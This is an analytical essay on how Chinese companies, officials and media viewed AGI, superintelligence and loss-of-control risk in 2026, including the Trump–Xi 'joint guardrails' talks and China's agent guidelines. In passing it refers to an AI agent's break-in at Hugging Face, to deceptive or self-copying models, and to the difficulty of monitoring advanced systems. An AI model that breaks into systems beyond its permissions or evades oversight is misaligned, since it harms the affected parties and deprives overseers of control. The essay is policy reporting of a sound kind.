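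Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot names the same goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving systems. Alibaba's chief executive had gone further in September 2025, in a speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that the company's share price soared.

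Some of this is salesmanship. Alibaba's speech and even Liang's leaked remarks were addressed to potential investors, and ambitious goals help raise money. Chinese companies also have far less computing power than American ones. But it is no longer plausible that Chinese companies ignore AGI.

Chan's phrase still describes the government fairly well. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, whereas Chinese leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Zilan Qian adds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI arriving gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, and that this may reflect China's many robot factories and few advanced chips. People who expect this slower route will worry less about a sudden intelligence explosion in a data centre.

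jacquesthibs suggests a revised formula, in which Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. Zeng's interview about superintelligence in China Daily shows how someone can separate the two. Zeng calls AGI an information-processing tool with broad uses. He regards a superintelligence as something like a living being, with thoughts that humans could not understand or easily control. On this view a company can pursue AGI without coming near the danger. Self-training models weaken the distinction, because a tool that designs its own successor could become the other thing without anyone having decided to build it. Alibaba's roadmap dispenses with the distinction altogether.

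Company leaders say much less about how they would keep control. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They believe the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security, and that Chinese laboratories can use the results. This saves money, but it depends on the Americans succeeding and sharing what they find. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that no laboratory had yet solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems, according to Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026).

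### Trump, Xi and "joint guardrails"

American elites were more openly divided in late 2026 than Chinese ones. The heads of the largest AI companies and some members of Congress wanted to slow down because AI might endanger humanity. Trump replied that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared their fears to "hoaxes" such as climate change. Three days later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety commitment, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese elites disagree more quietly, about whether AI is just a tool. No head of a leading Chinese AI company appears to have asked for a slowdown, and no Chinese leader has called the danger a hoax. Judged by official statements alone, the Chinese government took loss of control more seriously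 that autumn than the Trump administration did.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They discussed AI again in Washington in September. China's foreign ministry then said that it "respects" Trump's new name for the technology, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This was a courtesy to Xi's host and is not evidence of Chinese views on superintelligence. ChinaTechNews quotes the ministry's hope that both sides would "seek consensus" as the technology develops.

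Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. That would extend an understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and gives few other details, according to jacquesthibs.

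It is therefore unclear what the guardrails are. Rules that keep a human in charge of missiles would reduce one route to catastrophe, but they would not affect how either country trains its models. The exchange still marked a change for Trump, who had refused in September to cooperate with China on AI because America was ahead, and eight weeks later announced joint limits.

### Guidelines, and a law still in preparation

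China has few binding rules that deal directly with loss of control, and the two frameworks are guidance. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures would help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in if someone noticed in time what the agent was doing.

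An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving its monitoring and supervision of AI risks but sets no test that models must pass. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors but do not provide for the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic has proposed.

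China's rules on political content are far more exact than its advice to treat deceptive or self-copying models with caution. Beijing has not published a figure for how much testing it expects before developers train a self-improving model.

### How much of this reaches the public

Ordinary Chinese readers had several chances to learn about loss of control in 2026. People's Daily ran an interview with Zeng in January and one with the governance scholar Xue Lan at the end of July, in which it asked Xue why some countries are more pessimistic about AI than others (translated on Pekingnology). *余华莘：人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), on the popular business site Sina Finance, explained existential risk in everyday language, including the argument that preventing extinction matters so much because humanity's future could be very long.

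Guancha, a nationalist news site, covered Pachocki's essay at length and rather luridly. The site compared AI researchers to gardeners who grow something in a greenhouse without knowing how it works inside, and warned that humans may be losing their understanding and control of AI. Phoenix, one of China's large news portals, carried it too, and censors do not seem to have objected.

Nobody has measured how many people read such articles or what they thought of them. The Chinese surveys that asked about human extinction date from 2021 to early 2026, before Xi's speech and the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't be used to tell whether either event changed people's views. Much of the coverage also still treats the danger as an American problem, so readers may not connect it to the apps on their own phones.

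Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (2026), a column in Beijing Youth Daily on 21 September, gives readers a reason to stay calm. It describes an engineer who resigned and accused two American laboratories of gambling with human lives. Yu concedes that nobody can be certain whether AI will turn against people, and that one cannot lightly dismiss the fear. But he thinks that people, not technology, cause disasters, and that in America the people in charge answer to investors. In China, he writes, the state will correct any force that threatens society's basic welfare, which may be why anxiety about AI is "hot in the West and cold in the East".
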